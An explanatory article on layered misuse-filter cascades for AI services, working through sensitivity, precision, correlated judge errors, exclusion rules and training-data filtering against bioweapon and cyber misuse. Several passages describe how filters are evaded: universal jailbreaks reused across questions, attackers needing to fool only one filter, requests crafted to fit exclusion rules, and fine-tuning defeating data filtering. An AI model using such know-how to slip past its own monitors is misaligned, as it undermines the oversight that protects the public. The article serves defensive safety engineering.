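# Layered classifier pipelines for detecting AI misuse with near-perfect sensitivity

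## What layered misuse filters do and how their errors are counted

AI developers use misuse filters to find and stop requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A misuse filter is a program that sorts text into suspicious and not suspicious. Some filters use fixed lists of terms. Others are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score how likely text is to be harmful. Large services often run several filters in sequence, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. Filters that need little computation check everything, and filters that need more re-examine whatever the earlier ones flagged.

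Developers also train the language models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, but this training has gaps, which filters are meant to cover. To measure how well their safeguards work, developers authorise people called red-teamers to attack them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, one GPT-5 model with no filter in place responded safely 92.1% of the time to difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety.

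Suppose a chat service handles millions of harmless exchanges a day, where an exchange is a user's input together with the model's response. Students ask about cell biology, and programmers ask about network security. A handful of other users want help building a weapon. The service's misuse filters have to stop those users without interfering with everyone else.

### Where a filter can sit

The most obvious place for a filter is the prompt, the text that the user sends. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt filters for requests related to cyberattacks, and its findings informed filters that Google now runs in public versions of its Gemini model. A prompt filter can stop a request before the model starts to answer, but it has no information about what the answer would have been.

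A filter that reads only the response can miss misuse, because an answer can look harmless without the question. An earlier system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used one filter on prompts and another on responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single filter on the whole exchange. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response in small batches as the model generates it, so it can stop an answer partway through. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange filter. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the improvement is plausible, but with a count of two the difference could easily be due to chance. The exchange filter also cost about 50% more to run.

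Some misuse spans several exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. A filter that checks one exchange at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the steps, so developers also look at an account's history. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's newest model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and the company has given its monitors more context on high-risk users.

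Filters can also screen a model's training data. OpenAI ran safety classifiers over GPT-5's training data to help keep out harmful or sensitive material. A false alarm at this stage removes a harmless document rather than causing a user to be refused, and a miss leaves a dangerous document for the model to learn from.

The same error measures apply in all of these positions. Only the unit changes: a prompt, an exchange, a document or an account.

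### The error measures

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and that 100 of them are harmful. The service runs one classifier, which flags 99% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
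| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

Six measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of truly harmful cases that the filter flags | 99 of 100, or 99% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases that the filter lets through (one minus sensitivity) | 1 of 100, or 1% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the filter flags | 99,999 of 9,999,900, or 1% |
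| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly | 100,098 of 10 million, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | 99 of 100,098, or about 0.1% |
| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that is truly harmful | 100 of 10 million, or 0.001% |

Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are actually harmful, can be very low even for an accurate classifier, because harmful exchanges are rare. There are roughly 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so if a classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds, about 999 of every 1,000 exchanges it flags are harmless.

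The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When harm is rare, precision is close to sensitivity × prevalence ÷ false positive rate. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% therefore barely improves precision, because it adds one correct flag while 100,000 flags are still wrong. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

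The formula also explains why precision on a test set can mislead. If half of the test cases were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. OpenAI published a precision of 64.7% for GPT-5's reasoning monitor, a language model that judges flagged content against a written policy. The company measured this on a deliberately difficult test set, and the figure would not hold for traffic with a different share of harmful cases. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a filter that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.999% of the exchanges in the example, compared with 99% for the classifier.

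Flag rate and false positive rate are easy to confuse, but the confusion usually matters little when few exchanges are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system on a month of live Claude traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of queries, which is a flag rate. In its summary of the work, Anthropic described the same 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, which would be a false positive rate. If 100 of 10 million exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them among its 5,000 flags, the false positive rate would still be 0.049%.

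The newer system is a large improvement on the company's first. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system's filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The same increase across the 10 million exchanges would mean 38,000 additional refusals a day. Yet the newer system's precision in the example could be no higher than 100 in 5,000, or 2%, so at least 98% of its flags would still fall on harmless exchanges.

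### Why developers want near-perfect sensitivity

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, rejected 99% "or even one in 100,000" as not enough for biological weapons and asked for something close to perfection. A sensitivity of 99% would be excellent for most content moderation, but in the example it means one missed harmful exchange a day. At 99.9%, the service would miss one every ten days. If Heidecke's "one in 100,000" refers to a miss rate, the service would miss one in a little under three years.

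The argument for such a demanding standard is the size of the possible harm. A spam filter can miss some messages because each miss does little harm, and users report misses, which helps the developer improve the filter. A biological attack could kill a great many people, so it is not an acceptable way to discover a filter's weak spots. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it did not consider it acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

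A reasonable objection is that most single misses would not lead to a catastrophe. The model may refuse the request anyway, and even if it complies, one answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it is "less concerned" about one response getting past one layer, and hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If an attacker needed 20 answers, and the filter had an independent 50% chance of catching each request, the chance of getting all 20 through would be about one in a million. On that reasoning, a fairly mediocre filter would be enough.

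The argument is weak where it assumes that misses are independent, because someone who finds a way past a filter can use it again. A jailbreak is a method of getting around a model's safeguards, and Cunningham and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. For an attacker with a universal jailbreak, 20 misses are not much less likely than one. The hypothesis about repeated help also fits a novice better than an expert, who might be missing only a single step. So "one miss could be catastrophic" overstates the danger of a typical miss, but there is still a case for very high sensitivity, because misses tend to come in clusters and those clusters are dangerous.

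Heidecke also told Axios that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly find the harmful uses that automated filters miss. Near-perfection in this sense is a goal for the whole system, including the people who investigate accounts afterwards.

### Why one sensitive classifier cannot do the blocking

If the service blocked every exchange that its 99% classifier flagged, it would refuse about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day to stop 99 harmful ones.

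These refusals would affect some users more than others. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. A harmless case that closely resembles a harmful one is called a hard negative. Security engineers and virologists routinely send such requests, so a false positive rate of 1% across all users could be many times higher for them. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

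Sending every flag to a human reviewer does not solve the problem either. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 100,000 flags a day would take more than 8,000 hours, or over 1,000 full-time reviewers. Each would handle about 100 flags per shift and find a real case about once every ten working days.

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold makes the same classifier more sensitive to harmful exchanges, but it also flags more harmless ones. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had prioritized high recall over precision and that its filters would sometimes block safe uses as a result.

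Developers get around this problem with a cascade, in which a flag from the first filter escalates the exchange to a more careful stage instead of blocking it at once. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some computing time, but the user may never notice it, so developers can set the first filter to flag very freely. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would mean about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals.

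Cost is another reason to build a cascade. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second language model of comparable ability to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service. A cascade runs the expensive model on only a small part of the traffic.

The difficulty moves to the second stage, which in the figures above has to release more than 99% of what it receives without releasing any of the few real cases. Any real case it releases is a miss for the whole system, however well the first stage did, because the sensitivities of successive stages multiply.

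### Near-perfect on which cases?

Developers have no agreed number for "near-perfect" sensitivity. They also cannot measure sensitivity directly on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. Every published figure refers to a set of collected and labelled cases, and depends heavily on which set was chosen. Even the labels are open to dispute, since experts disagree about where legitimate biology becomes dangerous.

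The figures for GPT-5's two filters show how much measured sensitivity depends on the test set. The first filter had a sensitivity of 96.0% at recognising conversations about biology, most of which are harmless. The reasoning monitor behind it had a sensitivity of 83.8% at picking out the dangerous content. OpenAI built the monitor's test set from borderline cases and from successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor may well do better on ordinary harmful requests, but the published figure does not measure this.

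Kramár and colleagues compare their filters by a single weighted score of false positives and misses, but they also measure misses separately on five sets: short attacks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, attacks in very long prompts, existing jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming. Filters trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones, and a pooled average could have hidden that weakness, particularly if most of the test cases had been short.

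Red-teaming results need even more care. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, after more than 1,700 hours of work. The filter's sensitivity can't be calculated from these figures (as 99.9995%, for instance), because many attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as the model refusing or giving a useless answer. The vulnerability is also a method that whoever has it could try again on other questions, rather than a single missed exchange. To qualify as high-risk, an attack had to answer more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

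## How errors combine when filters are chained

A developer who runs two filters has to decide in advance what happens when they disagree about an exchange. One option is to block the exchange only if both filters flag it. An ordinary cascade works this way, since whatever the first filter clears goes through. The other option is to block the exchange if either filter flags it. Compared with using either filter alone, the first rule produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and the second does the opposite.

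The service in the earlier example handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose the developer puts a sensitive filter that uses little compute in front of the original classifier. The new filter flags 99.5% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. The original classifier still flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones.

### When both filters must flag

The pair flags an exchange only when both filters flag it, so it can't catch more harmful exchanges than the less sensitive filter does alone, which here means 99% at most. For the same reason, it can't flag more than 1% of harmless exchanges.

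How far the pair falls below those limits depends on how often the two filters make the same mistakes. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent, so that an error by the first filter on some exchange tells you nothing about whether the second will also get it wrong. Then the rates multiply:

sensitivity = 99.5% × 99% = 98.5%

false positive rate = 5% × 1% = 0.05%

In a day, the first filter would escalate about 500,000 harmless exchanges, and the second would flag about 5,000 of them, compared with 100,000 for the classifier on its own. The cascade removes 95% of the false flags but misses one more harmful exchange about every two days. Precision rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. The classifier also examines only about one exchange in twenty, which cuts costs.

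### When either filter may flag

Under the other rule, a harmful exchange gets through only if both filters miss it. If the misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.5% × 1%, or 0.005%, which is one missed exchange every 200 days, and sensitivity is 99.995%. Even if they are not independent, sensitivity can't be lower than that of the more sensitive filter.

The pair now flags a harmless exchange if either filter does, so the false positive rate rises to 5% + 1% − 0.05%, or 5.95%. (The subtraction avoids double-counting exchanges that both filters flag.) That is about 595,000 harmless exchanges a day. Most of the cost saving disappears too, because the second filter has to examine the 95% of traffic that the first one cleared.

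No service could block 595,000 harmless exchanges a day to stop 100 harmful ones. The rule makes more sense where a false flag does little harm. For instance, a developer could let any of several low-compute filters escalate an exchange, then block it only if a more thorough filter also flags it.

### The arithmetic of a long cascade

The best-known early example of this arithmetic comes from *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which describes a cascade that finds faces in photographs. The cascade checks small windows of an image at every position and size, and rejects a window as soon as any stage classifies it as not containing a face.

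They worked through the case of a cascade with ten stages. If each stage passes on 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the other windows, then:

share of faces found = 0.99¹⁰ = about 90%

share of other windows wrongly reported as faces = 0.30¹⁰ = about 0.0006%

A typical image has about 50,000 windows, so this cascade would report a false face once in every three or four images. Each of the ten stages can wrongly pass nearly a third of the non-faces, as long as it hardly ever rejects a face. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones say that each stage should aim for an extremely high detection rate and a modest false positive rate, rather than a low overall error rate. They describe an extremely fast first filter that almost never missed a face but wrongly passed half of the non-faces.

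Developers of misuse filters can use the same design, but they need a sensitivity above 90%. Finding 90% of faces was a good result in 2001, when earlier systems found between 85% and 95%. In the running example, a filter with 90% sensitivity would miss ten harmful exchanges every day.

### Sensitivity budgets

A developer can work backwards from the sensitivity the whole cascade needs. To keep 99% overall with two equally sensitive stages, each needs √0.99, or about 99.5%. With ten stages, each needs 99.9%. If the target is 99.9% overall, two stages need 99.95% each.

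A 99% sensitivity target allows the whole pipeline to miss 1% of misuse. In the running example, the first filter misses 0.5% and the second misses 1% of what reaches it, for a total of about 1.5%. Because the second filter's misses alone reach the limit, improving the first filter would not be enough unless it missed nothing. To reach 99% overall, the developer would have to improve the second filter's sensitivity to about 99.5% or lower its threshold, which would let more false alarms through.

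The sum of the stages' miss rates is an upper limit on the cascade's miss rate, because the cascade can't miss more cases than its stages miss in total. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as every miss rate applies to the same population of harmful cases.

In practice, the filters' rates are often measured on different cases. OpenAI, for example, used a different test set for each of GPT-5's two filters and published sensitivities of 96.0% and 83.8%. Their product, about 80%, is therefore not an estimate of the pair's sensitivity on either set.

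Misses by human reviewers also count against the budget if the cases they clear are let through. Suppose reviewers checked every case the cascade flagged before the service blocked anything, and recognised 95% of the real ones. Overall sensitivity would drop from 98.5% to about 93.6%. Review would then cause more misses than both filters combined, yet it is easy to leave out of the calculation because it does not involve a classifier.

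### When the filters make the same mistakes

Viola and Jones measure each stage's rates only on the cases that reach that stage. With rates defined this way, the multiplication rule is exact even if the filters' errors are correlated. If the first filter escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade's false positive rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%.

Testing each filter separately on ordinary traffic and multiplying the results is misleading. The second filter receives only the exchanges that the first one flagged as suspicious, which include a disproportionate number of hard negatives. In Viola and Jones's face detector, the image windows that passed the first stage were harder to classify than typical ones, so later stages had higher false positive rates at the same detection rate. A classifier that flags 1% of all harmless exchanges might easily flag 10% of the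 harmless ones that reach it in a cascade.

The filters' individual miss rates limit how much this could matter, however their errors are related. Of every 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first filter misses 5, and the second would miss 10 if it examined them all. The cascade misses 15 if these two groups don't overlap and 10 if the second group includes all of the first, so its sensitivity is between 98.5% and 99%.

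The limits on false alarms are much further apart, and the cascade's false positive rate can be anything from 0 to 1%. On a day's harmless traffic, the first filter flags 500,000 exchanges, and the second would flag 100,000 if it ran on all of it. If the two groups don't overlap, the cascade raises no false alarms. If the 100,000 are all among the 500,000, the first filter removes none of the second filter's false alarms, and the rate is 1%.

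The table below compares the two rules. It includes a case in which the filters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the filters always err together.

| | No shared errors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Most overlap possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both must flag** | | | | |
| Missed per 1,000 harmful | 15 | 14.95 | 14.2 | 10 |
| Harmless flagged per day | 0 | 5,000 | 27,000 | 100,000 |
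| **Either may flag** | | | | |
| Missed per 1,000 harmful | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Harmless flagged per day | 600,000 | 595,000 | 573,000 | 500,000 |

When both filters must flag an exchange, shared errors improve sensitivity slightly, but they can greatly increase false alarms. A correlation of only 0.1 between the filters' errors raises the number of false flags from 5,000 to about 27,000 a day. The filters rarely err on harmless exchanges, so they very rarely both err by chance, and even a weak tendency to err together produces many more false flags than chance does.

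When either filter can flag on its own, the effect is reversed, because a miss now requires both filters to be wrong. The same correlation of 0.1 increases misses fifteenfold, from one every 200 days to about one every two weeks, while false alarms change by only a few percent. Under either rule, the developer should worry about shared errors of the type that requires both filters to fail, because the second filter was meant to make that type rare.

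The limits of 98.5% and 99% on a cascade's sensitivity assume that the individual filters have sensitivities of 99.5% and 99%. Someone trying to evade the filters can lower those rates, and the cascade's sensitivity with them. Requiring both filters to flag a request reduces false positives, but it also means an attacker only has to fool one of them. If a flag from either filter were enough, the attacker would have to fool both with the same request.

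### Mixing the two rules

A developer can apply different rules to different exchanges. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade whose first stage, an activation probe, has two thresholds. The system clears prompts with very low probe scores and flags prompts with very high ones. A language model classifies only the prompts in between.

Suppose the first filter gives 600 of 1,000 harmful exchanges a very high score, 395 a middling score and 5 a very low score. If the second filter checks only the middle group and catches 99% of it, it misses about 4. The system then misses about 9 in total, compared with about 15 if the second filter had to confirm every flag. However, harmless exchanges that score above the upper threshold are also flagged without a second check. If 0.01% of harmless exchanges scored that high, they would add roughly 1,000 false flags a day.

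Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model could give a lower weighted error than using either alone, even when the language model decided only about 8% of cases. But the error bars overlapped for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Judges from the same model family

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe the problem of shared errors in terms of likelihood ratios. A filter's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. It tells you how much a flag should raise the odds that a case is real:

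odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The first filter in the running example has a ratio of 99.5% ÷ 5%, or about 20, and the second has a ratio of 99. If the filters' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 1,970. The odds that an exchange is harmful start at about 1 to 100,000, so they rise to about 1 to 51 after both filters flag it. This matches the precision of 1.9% above.

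Noumi and colleagues apply the idea to automated red-teaming, where a program must decide which attacks on a model have succeeded. In their example, 5% of attacks succeed. A simple scorer that looks for telltale phrases catches 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures. Its likelihood ratio is 3, and only 14% of the attacks it flags are real successes. They then add a language model as a judge, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%. The combined ratio is 25.5, and precision rises to 57%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to about 77%. That loss may be acceptable when the aim is to save reviewers' time, but it would be far too large for a filter against biological weapons.

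The gain in precision depends on the judge making different mistakes from the scorer. Noumi and colleagues argue that if both are language models from the same family with different prompts, they will tend to fail on the same inputs. In their model, the judge repeats some share of the scorer's mistakes. As that share grows, the judge's ratio falls, and they say it reaches 1 when the judge repeats every mistake. A ratio of 1 means that the second stage adds no information. The ratio could also fall slightly below 1. A judge that confirmed every false alarm but still rejected 15% of the real successes would have a ratio of 0.85, so adding it would lower precision as well as sensitivity.

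A complete collapse is an extreme case, and the paper's figures are illustrations rather than measurements. In the running example, the second filter flags only 1% of all harmless exchanges, so it can repeat at most a fifth of the first filter's false alarms, and its ratio can't fall below about 5. But a drop from 99 to 5 would still raise the number of false flags from 5,000 a day to 100,000.

Noumi and colleagues recommend a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. Choosing another provider may help less than expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with reference labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time.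 Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors from three Gemini models, all from one provider, had a lower correlation of 0.42. If the running example's two filters shared false alarms at 7.7 times the independent rate, they would produce about 38,500 false flags a day.

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is scored as wrong. When judges are right more than 90% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a good part of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they ran that test on a group of smaller models that were right only 63% of the time, so it is weak evidence about the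 stronger ones.

Choosing between two responses is also a different task from spotting misuse. The result doesn't provide a correlation that a developer could use for misuse filters, but it is a good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent just because the models come from different companies.

Using a weaker model as the second judge would reduce the overlap in errors, but that model may make too many errors to be useful. In the same experiments, the errors of the leading models and those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was correct on 91.5% of the pairs, while a vote of just the GPT, Claude and Grok models was correct on 93.3%. A second filter that uses a different kind of evidence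 may be better. One candidate is an activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal states instead of the text.

Adding more judges of the same sort does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well a panel of nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. The models voted rather than filtering in sequence, so the figure of two does not apply directly to a cascade. Still, a developer who multiplied together the false positive rates of five similar language models would probably greatly underestimate how many false alarms a cascade of them would produce.

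### Does a cascade beat a single classifier?

A developer could also train one large classifier in place of several small ones. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers with a single 200-feature classifier. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster because its first stage discarded most of the image. On this evidence, the main reason to use a cascade is speed.

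In a recent comparison, a cascade was also slightly more accurate than a single classifier. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) tested both on finding attacks on a website in its security logs. The cascade's first stage separated attacks from normal activity, and its second stage sorted the attacks into six types. The single classifier chose between normal activity and the six types in one step. Out of about 8,000 attacks, the cascade missed 131 and the single classifier missed 143. Each raised 12 false alarms.

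This result is weak evidence for chaining misuse filters. The second stage only identifies the type of attack and can't clear a false alarm, so the system never requires two filters to agree. The improvement came from giving the first stage a simpler task. The difference of 12 misses is also small. Another single classifier, built with a different algorithm, missed 174, so the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered more than the number of stages.

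The data further limit the result. Alboushy and colleagues collected all of them from one deliberately vulnerable web application and used a script to simulate normal users. Each type of attack came from its own network address, and the classifiers used features based on each address's recent activity. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned to recognise the addresses instead of the attacks.

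Attacks also made up about 86% of the events, whereas most exchanges a misuse filter checks are harmless. The 12 false alarms came from only about 1,270 normal events, a false positive rate of just under 1%. At that rate, the service in the running example would flag about 95,000 harmless exchanges a day.

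## Rule-based screens: keywords, patterns, file matching and exclusions

A rule-based screen checks text or files against fixed conditions, such as a list of words, and needs less computing power than any other type of first filter in a cascade. An item either meets the condition or doesn't, so there is usually no score on which to set a threshold.

Developers use rules for three jobs. Keyword lists flag suspicious text for closer review. File matching blocks copies of known illegal images without further checks. Exclusion rules clear material that the developer believes is harmless. The consequences of a wrong match differ between these jobs, so a rule that works well in one can be dangerous in another.

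### Keyword lists

A keyword list escalates a prompt, an exchange or a document if its text meets a condition, and otherwise lets it pass. The condition can be a single word, a pattern (such as a certain word followed by a number) or a minimum number of matches.

A keyword list misses any harmful text that contains none of its terms. Adding terms catches more of these texts, and the list can be long because a match only escalates the text. Requiring two matches instead of one reduces false alarms but misses harmful texts that contain only one of the terms. A list that works well on documents could be much less sensitive on prompts, because a scientific paper has thousands of words in which a term could appear, while a prompt may have ten.

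Keyword lists are rarely precise enough to justify blocking users. Most words that appear in dangerous biology also appear in ordinary biology, and matching words against a list ignores how the text uses them.

### Matching known files

File matching relies on hashes, short codes computed from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images, so a service can detect these images without holding copies itself. The service computes the hash of each uploaded file and blocks the file if its hash is on the list.

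With an exact hash, two different files almost never share a code, so nearly all false alarms come from mistakes in the list. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so the screen misses the altered copy. Perceptual hashes give similar images similar codes, and the service counts two codes as a match if they differ in only a few places. This catches resized or recompressed copies, but some harmless images also match by chance, and the developer has to choose how much difference to allow.

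A hash match can justify blocking on its own because someone has already examined the original image and judged it illegal. Hash matching only recognises known images, so it can't detect new ones. Users and models write nearly every harmful exchange from scratch, so hash matching would catch almost none of them. It is more useful for uploaded files, and for removing copies of known documents from training data.

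### Exclusion rules

An exclusion rule usually releases content that an earlier filter flagged if the content matches a pattern the developer considers harmless. Suppose a filter keeps flagging a laboratory safety notice that thousands of students paste into their questions. The developer could write a rule that releases any exchange containing the notice. This would stop the false alarms, but it would also release a harmful request that included the same notice.

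Exclusion rules are the most dangerous of the three because the harm they do goes unnoticed. When a developer adds one, false alarms drop the same day and users stop complaining. But a harmful exchange that the rule releases looks like any other unflagged exchange, and no reviewer sees it. A developer who judges rules by the number of false alarms will therefore keep adding exclusions.

*Operationalizing Linguistic Methods through Prompt-Engineering Skills* (Wu and Liu, 2026) measured this hidden loss in an unrelated field, using a pipeline that searches Chinese web text for newly coined words. In one stage, five exclusion rules discard character strings that begin or end in ways real words seldom do. The rules discarded 33,676 of 226,959 candidates, or about 15%. Wu and Liu also traced words from a published dictionary of new Chinese words through the pipeline, and the rules discarded 24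 of the 1,198 that reached them, or 2%. Wu and Liu had already checked the rules against a list of typical new words, but without the dictionary they would have had no sign of the loss.

A 2% loss would exceed the 1% of harmful exchanges that a misuse filter aiming for 99% sensitivity can miss. In the two-filter cascade from the running example, the first filter escalates about 500,000 harmless exchanges a day and 99 or 100 harmful ones. An exclusion rule with Wu and Liu's rates, placed between the two filters, would cut the second filter's load by about 74,000 exchanges a day. It would also let through two harmful exchanges a day, raising the cascade's misses from about 1.5 a day to 3.5.

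A stage that considers more context can sometimes clear false alarms more safely than a fixed rule can. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, it flagged some harmless discussions of current events. In a later step, a model reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. A fixed rule that released anything about the news would have cleared them too, but it would also have released any harmful request that mentioned the news.

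### Admitting an exclusion rule

Some exclusion rules are still worth having, particularly when one harmless template causes a large share of the false alarms. Before adding one, a developer can put it through four checks:

1. Run the rule on every known harmful case, including successful attacks from red-teaming. If it would release any of them, narrow it or reject it.
2. Run it on constructed variants of those cases, such as the same content rewritten as an article, a lecture or an exam question. A rule can pass the first check simply because the known cases all look alike.
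3. Once the rule is live, log everything it releases, together with the name of the rule and the score that the earlier filter gave. Wu and Liu label every candidate with the rule or model that decided its fate, which makes it possible to trace errors later.
4. Regularly send a random sample of the releases to the most careful reviewer available. Harmful cases are rare, so a clean sample is only weak evidence that the rule is safe.

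The developer should also test all the exclusion rules together, because their losses add up. Ten rules that each release a different 0.2% of harmful cases would together release 2%. The developer can also ignore an exclusion rule whenever the earlier filter gave a very high score. It should keep the rules confidential, since anyone who knows what a rule releases can write a request to fit it.

### Keywords plus a classifier: filtering training data

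The clearest published example of a keyword list feeding a classifier comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a language model's training data would keep the model ignorant of the subject. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because developers can't filter how people use their own copies.

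The researchers targeted scientific text on subjects that experts associate with biological weapons, such as certain areas of virology, rather than targeting weapons instructions directly. To build the keyword list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects, then asked it to confirm that each term was relevant. They kept terms that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, and many are innocuous on their own, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

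Any document with at least two of the terms went on to the second stage. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, or about 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The second stage was a small classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this very low threshold, the classifier removed 4.96% of the documents in the final phase, a little over half of those it received. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed only 2.02%.

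On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the keyword list had a sensitivity of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. It missed about 194 of 9,782 target documents and flagged roughly half of the harmless ones, many of which were biology papers and therefore hard negatives.

O'Brien and colleagues then added web documents to the test set, and the sensitivity rose slightly, to 98.21%. The increase is not evidence that the list works on web pages, because they took the added documents only from those the list had already flagged. These added 1,027 guaranteed catches, which account for the whole increase. The list's sensitivity on web pages could be lower, because its terms came from scientific papers. The sensitivity of the full pipeline can only be lower still, since the classifier releases some of what the list catches.

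The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions about the target subjects. The table shows their accuracy in two formats. In the first, the model sees four answers and chooses one. In the second, it rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% in both.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Target subjects, choosing from four | Target subjects, rating separately | General ability |
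|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All the filters greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the target subjects and had little effect on its general ability. Each row describes a single trained model, so differences of a point or two between the filters may be due to chance. The classifier mainly helped by keeping more harmless science in the training data. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

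In the second row of the table, the keyword list removed documents without a classifier to correct its mistakes. This was tolerable for training data, but in the running example, a chat service that blocked 8.42% of its exchanges would refuse about 840,000 a day.

The filtered models also did poorly on the missing material even after further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about it. However, they could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Combining further training with information in the prompt defeated the protections of all the models, including those with additional safeguards.

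The machine-learning conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) left the shares of documents escalated and removed unchanged. O'Brien has separately written that data filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* announces GRAM, a joint 2026 project motivated by the problem that a model can't learn biology without learning some virology.

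### Anthropic's version

Anthropic tried using a classifier instead of a keyword list as the first stage. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute used a list of names associated with such weapons and scored each document by how densely those names appeared in it.

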